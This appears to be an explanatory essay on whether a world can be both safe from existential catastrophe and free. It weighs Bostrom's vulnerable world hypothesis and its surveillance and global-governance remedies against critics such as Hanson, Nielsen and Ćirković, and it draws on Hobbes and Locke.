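# Can a world be both safe and good? Consent, coercion and long-run survival

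## What do "safe", "good" and "coercive" mean here?

Existential risks are dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. People who take these dangers seriously disagree about how much power anyone should hold to prevent them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be ruined unless policing and global governance become much stronger. Critics reply that a power strong enough to prevent this would itself be among the worst long-run dangers, and that defensive technology, agreement and limited government can make the world safe enough.

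The two camps often use the same words to mean different things. "Safe" can mean that nobody dies or that nothing irreplaceable is lost. "Coercion" can refer to parking fines or to secret police.

### Catastrophes that leave people alive

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for a danger that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* records that he kept both parts of this definition when he revised the wording ten years later. Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

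The number of deaths does not settle whether an event is an existential catastrophe. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers research organisation 80,000 Hours. But the regime fell, and most of the world had never been under it. A civilization's collapse counts only if it is global, according to the entry *Existential catastrophe* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Conversely, the entry says, our species could survive indefinitely and still never become what it might have been.

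In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord classifies existential catastrophes by the outcome they make permanent: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilization in a terrible form, "with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia). If extinction is so bad largely because it closes off the future, then a tyranny that does the same is also an existential catastrophe, even if it kills no one.

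Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them. The EA Forum's summary of his scheme illustrates each kind with another writer's example:

- Some people want an *enforced* dystopia and impose it on the rest. This is the familiar kind, the boot on the human face in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. North Korea is arguably a local case.
- Nobody wants an *undesired* dystopia. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Each citizen hates the system, and each obeys it for fear of all the others.
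- Most people want a *desired* dystopia, which is nonetheless worth very little. Bostrom's example is a brilliant technological society that has handed everything over to digital minds which, as it turns out, feel nothing at all.

Alexander's toy society is unfree even though it has no dictator to remove, so a world can be unfree through a failure of coordination alone. Most of the argument about surveillance and central power concerns enforced unfreedom instead.

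*Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could kill everyone and how likely it is, uses "existential risk" more narrowly, to mean only extinction, and describes the dystopian scenarios as "more esoteric". That definition is reasonable for estimating the odds of extinction but poor for judging a world police force, because it leaves out the main objection to such a force, that it could lead to dystopia.

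Even among those who accept the wide category, the definition is unsettled. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys whether to define it by looking back at a loss that has already happened or by looking forward, in terms of either lost potential or lost expected value. The choice matters for tyrannies. Suppose a regime takes over the whole world and has a 90% chance of lasting forever. If life under it is worth almost nothing, the expected value of the future drops by about nine tenths at the takeover, so on an expected-value definition the catastrophe has already happened. On a backward-looking definition, the answer depends first on whether anybody escaped. On a definition based on potential, it depends on whether a one-in-ten chance of escape means that the potential is still there.

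Moral theories also differ on what counts as a dystopia. According to the EA Forum, a classical utilitarian might call a world dystopian if it stayed forever at the living standard of today's most privileged people, because so much more happiness was possible. Few other people would. Calling a permanent tyranny a catastrophe therefore depends on a value judgment as well as a definition, because the loss has to be drastic. On most moral views, Orwell's world would qualify, but a mild, competent and permanent guardianship is harder to judge.

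### Low risk that stays low

*Existential security* is a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. A world that merely gets through the next dangerous decades has not reached it. Any constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough time. At a steady 1% per century, the chance of surviving a hundred centuries is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. At 0.1% per century, the chance rises to about 90%, but over a thousand centuries it is again about 37%. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves every century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 98%.

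Existential risk includes permanent tyranny as well as extinction. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a world police cuts the risk of extinction from 1% a century to 0.1%, but creates a 2% chance per century of a regime that nobody can ever remove. Fewer people would die in disasters, but the risk of existential catastrophe would roughly double. In this literature, a permanent tyranny is therefore not "safe" even if nobody dies. 80,000 Hours describes a lasting totalitarian regime as being as bad as extinction, or worse.

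80,000 Hours puts the chance of such a regime below 1%, based on what it calls "a highly simplified calculation", and says the estimate is very uncertain. A defender of strong central power can accept every definition so far and still argue that extinction is the more likely danger, because none of the definitions covers how likely such a regime is.

### Force, and force that nobody can remove

*Coercion* is securing compliance by force or the threat of it. Every state does this, for example when it enforces tax law, speed limits or quarantine. Political philosophers commonly describe the state by its monopoly on legitimate violence. Barrett and Schmidt (2022) remark in *Longtermist political philosophy* that this monopoly makes a government "an actor like no other".

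In one town, an elected council passes a fire code that requires every restaurant to have a second exit. An inspector visits once a year. An owner who refuses to comply is fined, and if she still refuses, the police padlock her door. In the next town, an unelected governor imposes the same code by decree and enforces it the same way. Both towns coerce their restaurant owners, and people in the restaurants are equally safe from fire.

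In the first town, the owner can sue, complain to the newspaper, campaign for repeal and help vote the council out, while in the second she can only ask the governor to change his mind. *Coercive control* is coercion by a power that those subject to it cannot contest, limit or remove, such as the governor's. In an *order by consent*, the governed mostly accept the rules, including the enforced ones, and can contest and change them. It does not require each owner to agree to every rule.

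This way of drawing the line takes a side in an old argument about freedom. Barrett and Schmidt set out three conceptions of it:

- For liberals, freedom is mainly a matter of having options, and by that measure the two restaurant owners are equally free for as long as the governor behaves.
- Republicans (the philosophical tradition, not the party) think that freedom also requires the absence of domination, and a person dominates you if he holds uncontrolled power to interfere with you, whether he uses it or not. A kind governor dominates his town as surely as a cruel one.
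- Libertarians tie freedom to property rights, including each person's ownership of herself.

The distinction between coercion and coercive control comes from republican political theory. Liberals have little reason to object to it in practice, since Barrett and Schmidt report that most liberals think republican institutions tend to leave people with more options anyway.

The line is also blurry, because contestability comes in degrees and real governments fall all along the scale. Councils gerrymander, courts defer to the police, and a permanent minority can lose every vote it takes part in.

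*Authoritarian* regimes are towards the far end. In these regimes, a ruler or a small group holds political power, and the public has no effective means of challenging it. According to 80,000 Hours, V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, classes about half of the world's countries as autocracies and a fifth as closed autocracies, in which citizens do not vote for their leaders or legislators at all. A *totalitarian* regime is an authoritarian one that also seeks to control private life and thought. 80,000 Hours says that such regimes usually use mass violence, surveillance, intrusive policing and an official ideology.

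Coercive control is broader than either. A world agency that monitored every biology laboratory and answered to nobody, but did not try to control what people thought or said, would exercise coercive control without being totalitarian. Someone who proposes such an agency is not proposing Orwell's world, though critics fear that the agency could lead to it.

Hardly anyone in this debate wants a world with no force at all. That is an anarchist position, and a minority one even among anarchists, many of whom accept force in self-defence. Tolstoy, who rejected both the state and all violence, came close to it. Libertarians, by contrast, often allow interference with one person to stop him from interfering with another. On Barrett and Schmidt's reading, even Robert Nozick, the best known libertarian, thought that preventing "catastrophic moral horrors" might override rights.

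### Four kinds of world

Crossing safe and unsafe with free and unfree gives four combinations.

| | Free: people can contest and remove power | Unfree: they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe: existential risk is low and stays low** | An order by consent that keeps the dangers down | Coercive control that keeps the dangers down and still leaves a way out, or costs little of the future's value |
| **Unsafe** | Open societies in which an arms race or a few people could end everything | A tyranny that stumbles into disaster, or one that is itself the disaster because it is terrible and nobody can ever end it |

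The usual picture of "safe but unfree" is a global police state in which everyone survives. If that state is permanent and deprives humanity of most of its potential, it belongs in the bottom right corner. Fewer cases belong in the top right corner than it seems. They include emergency powers that people really can end later, and perhaps the mild permanent guardianship, for anyone who thinks little of value would be lost under it.

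"Good" is the loosest of the three terms. Most views count freedom as part of a good world, but a free and safe world could still be cruel to animals, stagnant or mediocre. Some writers therefore aim only for a society from which people can steer towards something close to the best, rather than for a perfect one. The philosopher William MacAskill calls such a society viatopia.

### Schmachtenberger's three attractors

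Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, which studies governance and collective intelligence, gives a popular account of the difficulty. He argues that growing technological power pulls civilization towards two attractors, a term from dynamical systems for states that a system tends to move towards from many starting points. *In Search of the Third Attractor* (2022) describes them as chaotic breakdown and the oppressive control that people build in response to it. *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved* (2021), an episode of the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*, calls them chaos and oppression, and uses weak regulation in the West as the example of chaos and China's digital authoritarianism as the example of oppression.

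Schmachtenberger gave his reasoning in an interview with Hagens (2022), who hosts the podcast *The Great Simplification*. He starts with what he calls a multipolar trap, a race in which anyone who holds back loses to someone who does not. If one tribe spares the forest, its rival cuts the trees down and uses the wealth against it in the next war, so both tribes cut as fast as they can. Inside a country, the state can end the race by declaring a national park and forcibly stopping and jailing anyone who logs there. Nobody can do the same for the oceans or the atmosphere, because no one holds a monopoly of force over states. A body with that much power could do it, but Schmachtenberger argues that even if its first governors were good, somebody worse could eventually capture it. He therefore sees a need for a third attractor, a form of coordination that prevents the catastrophes and that nobody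 can corrupt or capture. He thinks this is possible, but compares it to threading the eye of a needle.

Conversely, at least as Benjamin Life paraphrases the argument in *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, a society that dismantles controls to escape oppression brings back the dangers it built them to prevent.

This is a useful statement of the problem, but it is not evidence. Schmachtenberger does not show that civilization has only two "attractors" or how strongly it is drawn to either, and he uses the term as a metaphor, without a fitted model. The national park example even counts slightly against him, since many countries protect forests by force without becoming tyrannies. Hagens made the opposite objection, that having a state did not seem to stop the race at home either, since Germany was burning coal and felling old forest for fuel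 and Brazil was clearing rainforest for soybeans. Schmachtenberger answered that the pressure on those states came from competition with other states, which may be true but would be hard to test.

80,000 Hours, which has no stake in his scheme, supports one half of the mechanism. It thinks strong international monitoring and enforcement may be needed to guard against catastrophic risks. It also worries that totalitarian actors could capture the institutions that do this work, and says it is unsure how to weigh that danger against the need for protection.

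### Hobbes and Locke

The worry is much older than the technology. Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, as the English civil wars were ending. He argued that people without a common power over them are roughly equal in the threat they pose to each other, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. Everyone therefore has reason to fear the others and strike first, even those who would much rather live in peace. His solution was for people to agree with one another to submit to a single sovereign. The sovereign makes no promise in return, so his subjects can never accuse him of breaking one, and they may not depose him. Hobbes knew that sovereigns abuse their power, but he thought even the worst abuses were barely noticeable compared with the miseries of civil war.

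Hobbes's sovereign rules by a kind of consent, which people give once, out of fear, and cannot withdraw. By the definitions above, this is coercive control, even though it begins with a contract. Hobbes allowed two exceptions: a subject may resist being killed, and the duty to obey lapses when the sovereign can no longer protect anyone.

John Locke answered the case for absolute rule in his *Two Treatises of Government*, published in 1689. He agreed that life without government is insecure because it lacks settled law, an impartial judge and someone to enforce judgments. But an absolute ruler doesn't solve these problems where his own conduct is concerned, because he still judges every dispute between himself and a subject, and he now has everyone's combined force behind him. Locke compared accepting such a ruler for safety to guarding against polecats and foxes and then consenting "to be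 devoured by lions". He argued that government should hold limited power on trust, and that the people may replace it when it betrays that trust.

Locke's own account of consent was weak. He thought a man agrees to obey a government merely by travelling on its roads. David Hume later compared this to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule because he does not jump into the sea. An order that people can contest and change does not depend on this fictional consent.

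Locke also argued that a man exposed to the arbitrary will of one ruler who commands 100,000 soldiers is much worse off than a man exposed to the arbitrary will of 100,000 separate individuals. That was plainly right in 1689, because each of the 100,000 could do only so much harm before his neighbours stopped him. It no longer holds if any one of them can build a weapon that kills everybody.

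## Why might survival require mass surveillance and a power above states?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen to a society in which one person could destroy a city or the whole world. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than wise policy. People cannot un-invent a technology, so their strategy is to hope that the urn contains no black balls.

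### "Easy nukes"

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom imagines different physics, in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

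In this alternative history, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret. But he cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret, and if he says nothing, they make the discovery themselves. Even if he convinces the American government and it closes every university physics department, some of the dismissed physicists work out what the danger was, and foreign scientists make the discovery independently. The government could try to ban the materials instead, but glass and batteries are everywhere and metal is indispensable. Soon extortionists, nihilists and curious people begin destroying cities. The survivors abandon the remaining cities, give up glass and electricity, and live with informers, police raids and executions on the spot.

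That is Bostrom's optimistic version. In his pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too poor to build more of them, and the danger returns whenever people relearn how to make glass and generators.

When Chris Anderson interviewed Bostrom at the TED conference in 2019, he objected that if nuclear explosions were that easy, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life to evolve. According to the transcript on Amara, Bostrom replied that some things, such as stacking ten blocks, are easy to do on purpose but never happen by chance in nature.

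The story is good evidence that existing institutions could not have coped if the physics had been different, but much weaker evidence about how likely a real discovery of this kind is.

### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis, as Bostrom states it, is a conditional. If technology keeps advancing, people will sooner or later be able to do things that will very probably devastate civilization, unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which has three relevant features:

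1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
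3. Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50% that lasts for over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. That share is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by at most 15% and largely recovered within a few years.

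This threshold is far below an existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose it because he thought losses on this scale would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance and world government, and that even people who hate both would accept them to prevent such losses. He may be right, but setting the threshold there complicates the comparison with tyranny. Humanity could recover from losing a sixth of its people, but a permanent global dictatorship is by definition irrecoverable. Bostrom also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe. Anyone who cares mainly about the very long run needs that version, which is harder to establish.

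### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by how they would lead to disaster.

- In a *Type-1* vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely. "Easy nukes" is the standard example. Ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.
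- In a *Type-2a* vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. During the Cold War, both superpowers kept missiles in submarines, and strategists widely believed that neither side could destroy the other's fleet in a first strike, so an attacker had to expect retaliation. They may have been wrong: Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that the Americans had at one time known exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whoever fired first would then survive relatively unscathed, and each side would have to fear that the other was about to fire.
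- In a *Type-2b* vulnerability, a great many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up. Bostrom's example is a planet whose climate is several times more sensitive than ours, so that the emissions that would warm our world by about 3°C would warm it by 15°C or 20°C.
- In a *Type-0* vulnerability, devastation is an accident. A physics experiment might, against all expectation, start converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" until nothing is left of the planet. Bostrom regards this as extremely unlikely, but an analysis can contain a mistake.

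American scientists made such a mistake before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. They calculated that the bomb would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing. A decade earlier, Manhattan Project scientists had calculated whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. Bostrom remarks that we were lucky the mistake was in the later calculation.

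However, he does not treat a burning atmosphere as a clear-cut Type-0 case, which requires that the people responsible would have gone ahead even if they had all been well coordinated. If the scientists had known of a 1% risk, they might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Rivalry as well as bad luck would then have caused the disaster.

### Ruling out the milder remedies

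Bostrom considers four general responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He argues for the last two largely on the grounds that the first two, and several narrower measures, are inadequate.

Giving up technological development altogether would mean stopping inventive work everywhere in the world. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He would, however, discourage particular lines of research, such as separating uranium isotopes with lasers, since cheaper enrichment would make bombs easier to build. He also favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. But this would not solve the problem if destruction still had the advantage over protection once all the relevant technology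 was mature, as it might.

Changing motives looks weak against Type-1 threats because one remaining attacker may be enough. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%. The estimate reflects uncertainty about how destructive a future weapon would be. Suppose the weapon lets an ordinary person kill at least a million people, and that death tolls of a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everybody are about equally likely. The number of attackers needed for devastation then ranges over about four orders of magnitude. Halving the number of would-be attackers reduces it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it would prevent devastation in roughly 0.3/4 of cases, or 7.5%.

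Motives are also hard to change when everyone is tempted. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person a small share of their income but ruins civilization if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% could tempt half of humanity. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2%, this would help only when the saving fell between those two figures. He is more hopeful about Type-2a threats, because changing the attitudes of a few governments could matter a great deal. Finland and Sweden, for example, would not rush to strike each other first.

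That leaves several narrower measures:

- Secrecy fails because other people rediscover the secret.
- Controlling materials works well for enriched uranium, but it would not work for glass and batteries.
- Deterrence does not stop people who accept their own destruction, even if the police catch every one of them afterwards.
- Caution by one laboratory or country does little if less careful ones follow.

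All of this is a persuasive argument that no single mild measure covers every case, but policing and global governance do not either. Bostrom claims only that the two together would stabilize most vulnerabilities, and by his own definition better coordination would not prevent a Type-0 accident. He lets the two strong measures make up for each other's gaps, but he does not ask how much of the danger the milder measures could remove if governments combined them too.

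The conclusion also follows partly from the definitions. A pathogen that cheap masks and vaccines could contain would not be a Type-1 vulnerability, because it would not make devastation extremely likely. If we assume a weapon that anyone can make and defences cannot stop, interception is nearly the only remedy left. The disagreement is about whether such a weapon will ever exist.

### The High-tech Panopticon

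To show what very effective preventive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. People may remove the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own, which include most rooms and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says in a note that the Orwellian names are intentional.

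He expects this to become affordable. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, he writes, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1% of its GDP. For today's roughly 8.3 billion people, that would be about $1.16 trillion a year, or just under 1% of world GDP at market exchange rates (nominal GDP), which is roughly $120 trillion. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP is over $200 trillion and the share is under 0.6%. In 2019 the claim held only at purchasing power parity, because the same price per person would have come to about 1.2% of nominal world GDP, which was then about $88 trillion. Nominal GDP is the better measure for cameras and chips, which trade at world prices, but purchasing power parity suits the officers' wages better.

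The arithmetic is sound, but the $140 is an assumption about future prices, not an estimate of what the system would cost. It amounts to 38 cents a day per person for the device, the transmission and analysis of 24 hours of video, and a share of a police force that works around the clock. The system has to include everyone, and in a country with an income of $1,000 a head, $140 is 14% of GDP, so richer countries would have to pay. Bostrom thinks the system would probably save money on balance at this price, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on courts and prisons.

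He sees two ways it could become politically possible. Societies might drift into it through one convenience after another, or a sudden threat might frighten governments into a crash programme. He suggests that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

### How many plots must the police stop?

If a biological weapon could kill billions in a single use, Bostrom says that states would have to prevent its misuse with "virtually perfect reliability". To see why, suppose that eight people or groups worldwide try to use such a weapon each year. This is a low number by Bostrom's standards. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Eight attempts a year would mean that about one in a thousand of them acts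 each year.

If the police stop a share *s* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is 1 − *s*ⁿ. Over a year *n* is 8, and over a century it is 800.

| Share of attempts stopped | Chance of a success within a year | Chance of a success within a century |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 99.97% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 55% |
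| 99.987% | 0.1% | just under 10% |

If there were eight plots a year, a police force that stopped 99% of them would be extraordinarily good by normal standards, but it would still let through about eight a century, and one is enough for catastrophe. To keep the risk over a century below 10%, the force could miss no more than about one plot in 7,600, or one in roughly 950 years.

The requirement depends heavily on how much damage each successful attack does. Suppose instead that 8,000 people each try once to blow up a city of a million, and the police stop 99% of them. The 80 who succeed kill 80 million people. That would be one of the worst events in history, but it is about 1% of humanity, well short of Bostrom's threshold.

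The risk also depends on the number of attempts. With 99% interception, a century's risk stays under 10% only if there are no more than ten attempts. Cutting the attempts from eight a year to four then barely helps, because the century's risk is still 98%. But if the police already stop 99.987% of attempts, the same cut lowers the risk from about 10% to about 5%. Bostrom's low estimate of what changing motives can achieve is therefore fair for a world with weak defences, but where policing is already very good, each would-be attacker who loses interest reduces the risk by much more.

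These numbers are all illustrative. Bostrom supports his view of the residual with general observations about human variety and with two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, that sought nuclear and biological weapons. Neither he nor anyone else has counted the people who would end civilization if they could. The formula also assumes that plotters do not learn from each other's failures, though real plotters would try to.

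### A power above states

Watching individuals does not help when the danger comes from governments. In the "safe first strike" scenario, each state may control its own territory perfectly and still have a strong incentive to attack. Bostrom notes that stronger domestic control might make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

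He argues that effective global governance would make the solution trivial, because a global institution could forbid every state to use the technology destructively. In the nuclear case, it could order all states to dismantle their weapons and send inspectors with as much access as they needed, or it could keep its own arsenal in case anyone cheated.

Type-1 threats need global governance too, because a single unpoliced country would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one country, with a good government and a constitutional right to privacy, refuses to monitor its citizens while a pathogen that could kill billions is within anyone's reach. Bostrom compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, except that it puts the rest of the world in far more danger. On this argument, every country would have to accept surveillance, and outsiders would impose it on any country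 whose citizens voted against it.

The power Bostrom describes has a narrow scope. It needs to suppress only acts that nearly everyone condemns, and to settle only those disputes between states that could devastate civilization. It need not run health care or trade. But his argument does not require it to be accountable. Bostrom writes that one dominant superpower imposing the necessary measures on everyone else in an emergency would be satisfactory as far as the hypothesis is concerned. The people under such a power would have no means of removing it, so it would be coercive control in the sense used here, even if it forbade few things.

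Bostrom argues against waiting until the danger is visible, because states are slow to cooperate even when everyone can see the threat. The superpowers lived with the risk of nuclear annihilation for decades, and spent more than $10 trillion on the weapons, without agreeing to get rid of them. He mentions in a note, however, that the Montreal Protocol succeeded in dealing with damage to the ozone layer. A Type-1 vulnerability might also give almost no warning. For example, a biology laboratory could publish a result, a blogger could explain how anybody could use it to kill millions, and the world would have days or hours to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and keeping it mostly on standby, which raises the separate question of whether anyone could stop it from being used more widely.

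### Does Bostrom recommend it?

Many people have taken Bostrom to advocate mass surveillance or world government. Futurism reported in 2019 that he argues mass government surveillance "will be necessary" to keep our own technology from destroying us. The Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell* reported in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* that he had argued in favour of it. In a lecture quoted by Reason (2025), the investor Peter Thiel counted him among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government in order to stop science.

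Thiel gets the purpose of policing and global governance backwards. Bostrom rejects a general halt to science, and he thinks one attraction of these measures is that they would make it safe to keep inventing.

The other reports are more accurate, but they leave out the conditions. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He explicitly declines to give an overall verdict.

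He also lists the dangers of both measures. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority control every part of life, and make people bland and guarded. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a bad ideology or a special interest captured it, political progress might end for good, because the regime could forbid the experiments that would show people a better way. At TED, according to the transcript on Amara, he interrupted the discussion to stress that both measures carry "massive risks". In an interview with UnHerd, he counted a global surveillance dystopia that nobody could overthrow as an existential risk.

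In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković sides with Bostrom on this point. He thinks some academic critics, including Hobson and Corry (2023) in *Existential security*, have misunderstood Bostrom, because the measures Bostrom describes are proportional to the threat and the panopticon is meant for a world unlucky enough to need it.

Still, the journalists had grounds for their reading. In the list of policy implications at the head of his article, Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with black balls like easily made bioweapons "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He argues that it might be worth accepting a higher risk of totalitarianism to gain that capacity. In his conclusion, he advises anyone with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes there may be the only general protection.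 By his own account, he says "almost nothing" about the downsides of either measure, because he considers them already well known. Since he gives many pages to the case for these measures and only a few paragraphs to the case against, readers can easily mistake the article for an endorsement.

He suggests starting with much more limited measures: background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of biological materials and equipment, protection for whistleblowers, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of putting a synthesis machine in every laboratory. He does not claim that the emergency has arrived. In a more recent interview, Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, he said that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from the stage at which they could destroy civilization.

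### Looking into the urn

Ćirković, an astronomer, accepts most of Bostrom's framework but thinks it intervenes too late, because policing and governance deal with dangerous technologies after somebody has invented them. He would rather identify these "black balls" before anyone invents them. His first proposal is a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which would show what each invention depends on and which branches lead to danger. He compares the task to repairing a car. A mechanic can find a fault among tens of thousands of parts because he knows roughly what each group of parts does, though the search might seem hopeless to a driver who knows nothing about engines. Forecasters already use patent analysis, expert surveys and computer models to make partial maps of particular industries.

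Bostrom's urn leaves little room for this, as he partly concedes. He suggests that the balls might have textures that give a clue to their colour, and his advice to slow dangerous technologies makes sense only if people can recognise some of them beforehand. But Ćirković does not deal with the obvious difficulty that a good map of the ways to destroy civilization would be extremely useful to the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can increase the risk by producing dangerous information, so somebody would have to decide who may see the map.

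His second proposal is to study the residual and ask what experiences lead a person to want devastation. He names one possible answer after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, a Chinese astrophysicist, watches Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković hypothesizes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilization, so limiting totalitarianism would shrink the residual.

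A novel and a body of scholarship on totalitarian psychology are thin support for this hypothesis. Aum Shinrikyo formed in democratic Japan, and Ye Wenjie's chief ally in the novel is an American billionaire whose radical environmentalism has turned him against humanity. But if the hypothesis is even partly right, it counts against the panopticon. Ćirković warns of a vicious circle in which expanding surveillance and policing radicalize more people, and so make the world more vulnerable. In the example above, if the system that stopped 99.987% of plots also doubled the number of plots, the risk over a century would rise from about 10% to about 19%.

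## Can defence keep up with attack?

Bostrom's case for near-perfect policing assumes a weapon that almost anyone can make and nobody can defend against. If protection works, civilization survives even when the police miss some plotters. The case for coercive control weakens if people can make protection cheap and general, and it weakens further if destruction is not getting easier.

### Is destruction getting easier?

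The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes and computers. In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that many people in technology believe this, but he has yet to see anyone show a data series with such a trend for any of these harms.

His post quotes two people who had looked for one. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. That is harder to refute than it sounds. A lone arsonist killed 192 people on the underground in Daegu, South Korea, in 2003, and arson is as old as cities. Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons and found a steep rise up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons came out level with the AK-47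 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams, so he found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. (A reader of the post objected that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build.)

The lack of a trend is decent evidence against a steady climb, but weak evidence against a sudden discovery. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nothing in the history of conventional explosives would have shown him he was wrong.

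Michael Nielsen, a physicist, also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium sand, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire, and the inhabitants would find the idea absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. After that, any of them could set the whole surface alight. Nielsen admits that he has not done the detailed calculations, but the example gives a good reason to doubt that a long safe history shows that a world is safe.

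Hanson also worries, for reasons that don't depend on data, that policy built around unlikely, extreme scenarios may go wrong, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. There are extreme scenarios on the other side too, so we have to weigh a tiny chance that only a world government can save us against a tiny chance that a world government would ruin us, and nobody is good at judging such small chances.

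### How vulnerable?

Nielsen's *Friendly World Hypothesis* is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view. The hypothesis is that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. He thinks most people who work in science and technology assume this without arguing for it. The hypothesis would be false if there were *recipes for ruin*, his term for simple, cheap instructions for immense destruction that are almost impossible to govern once known.

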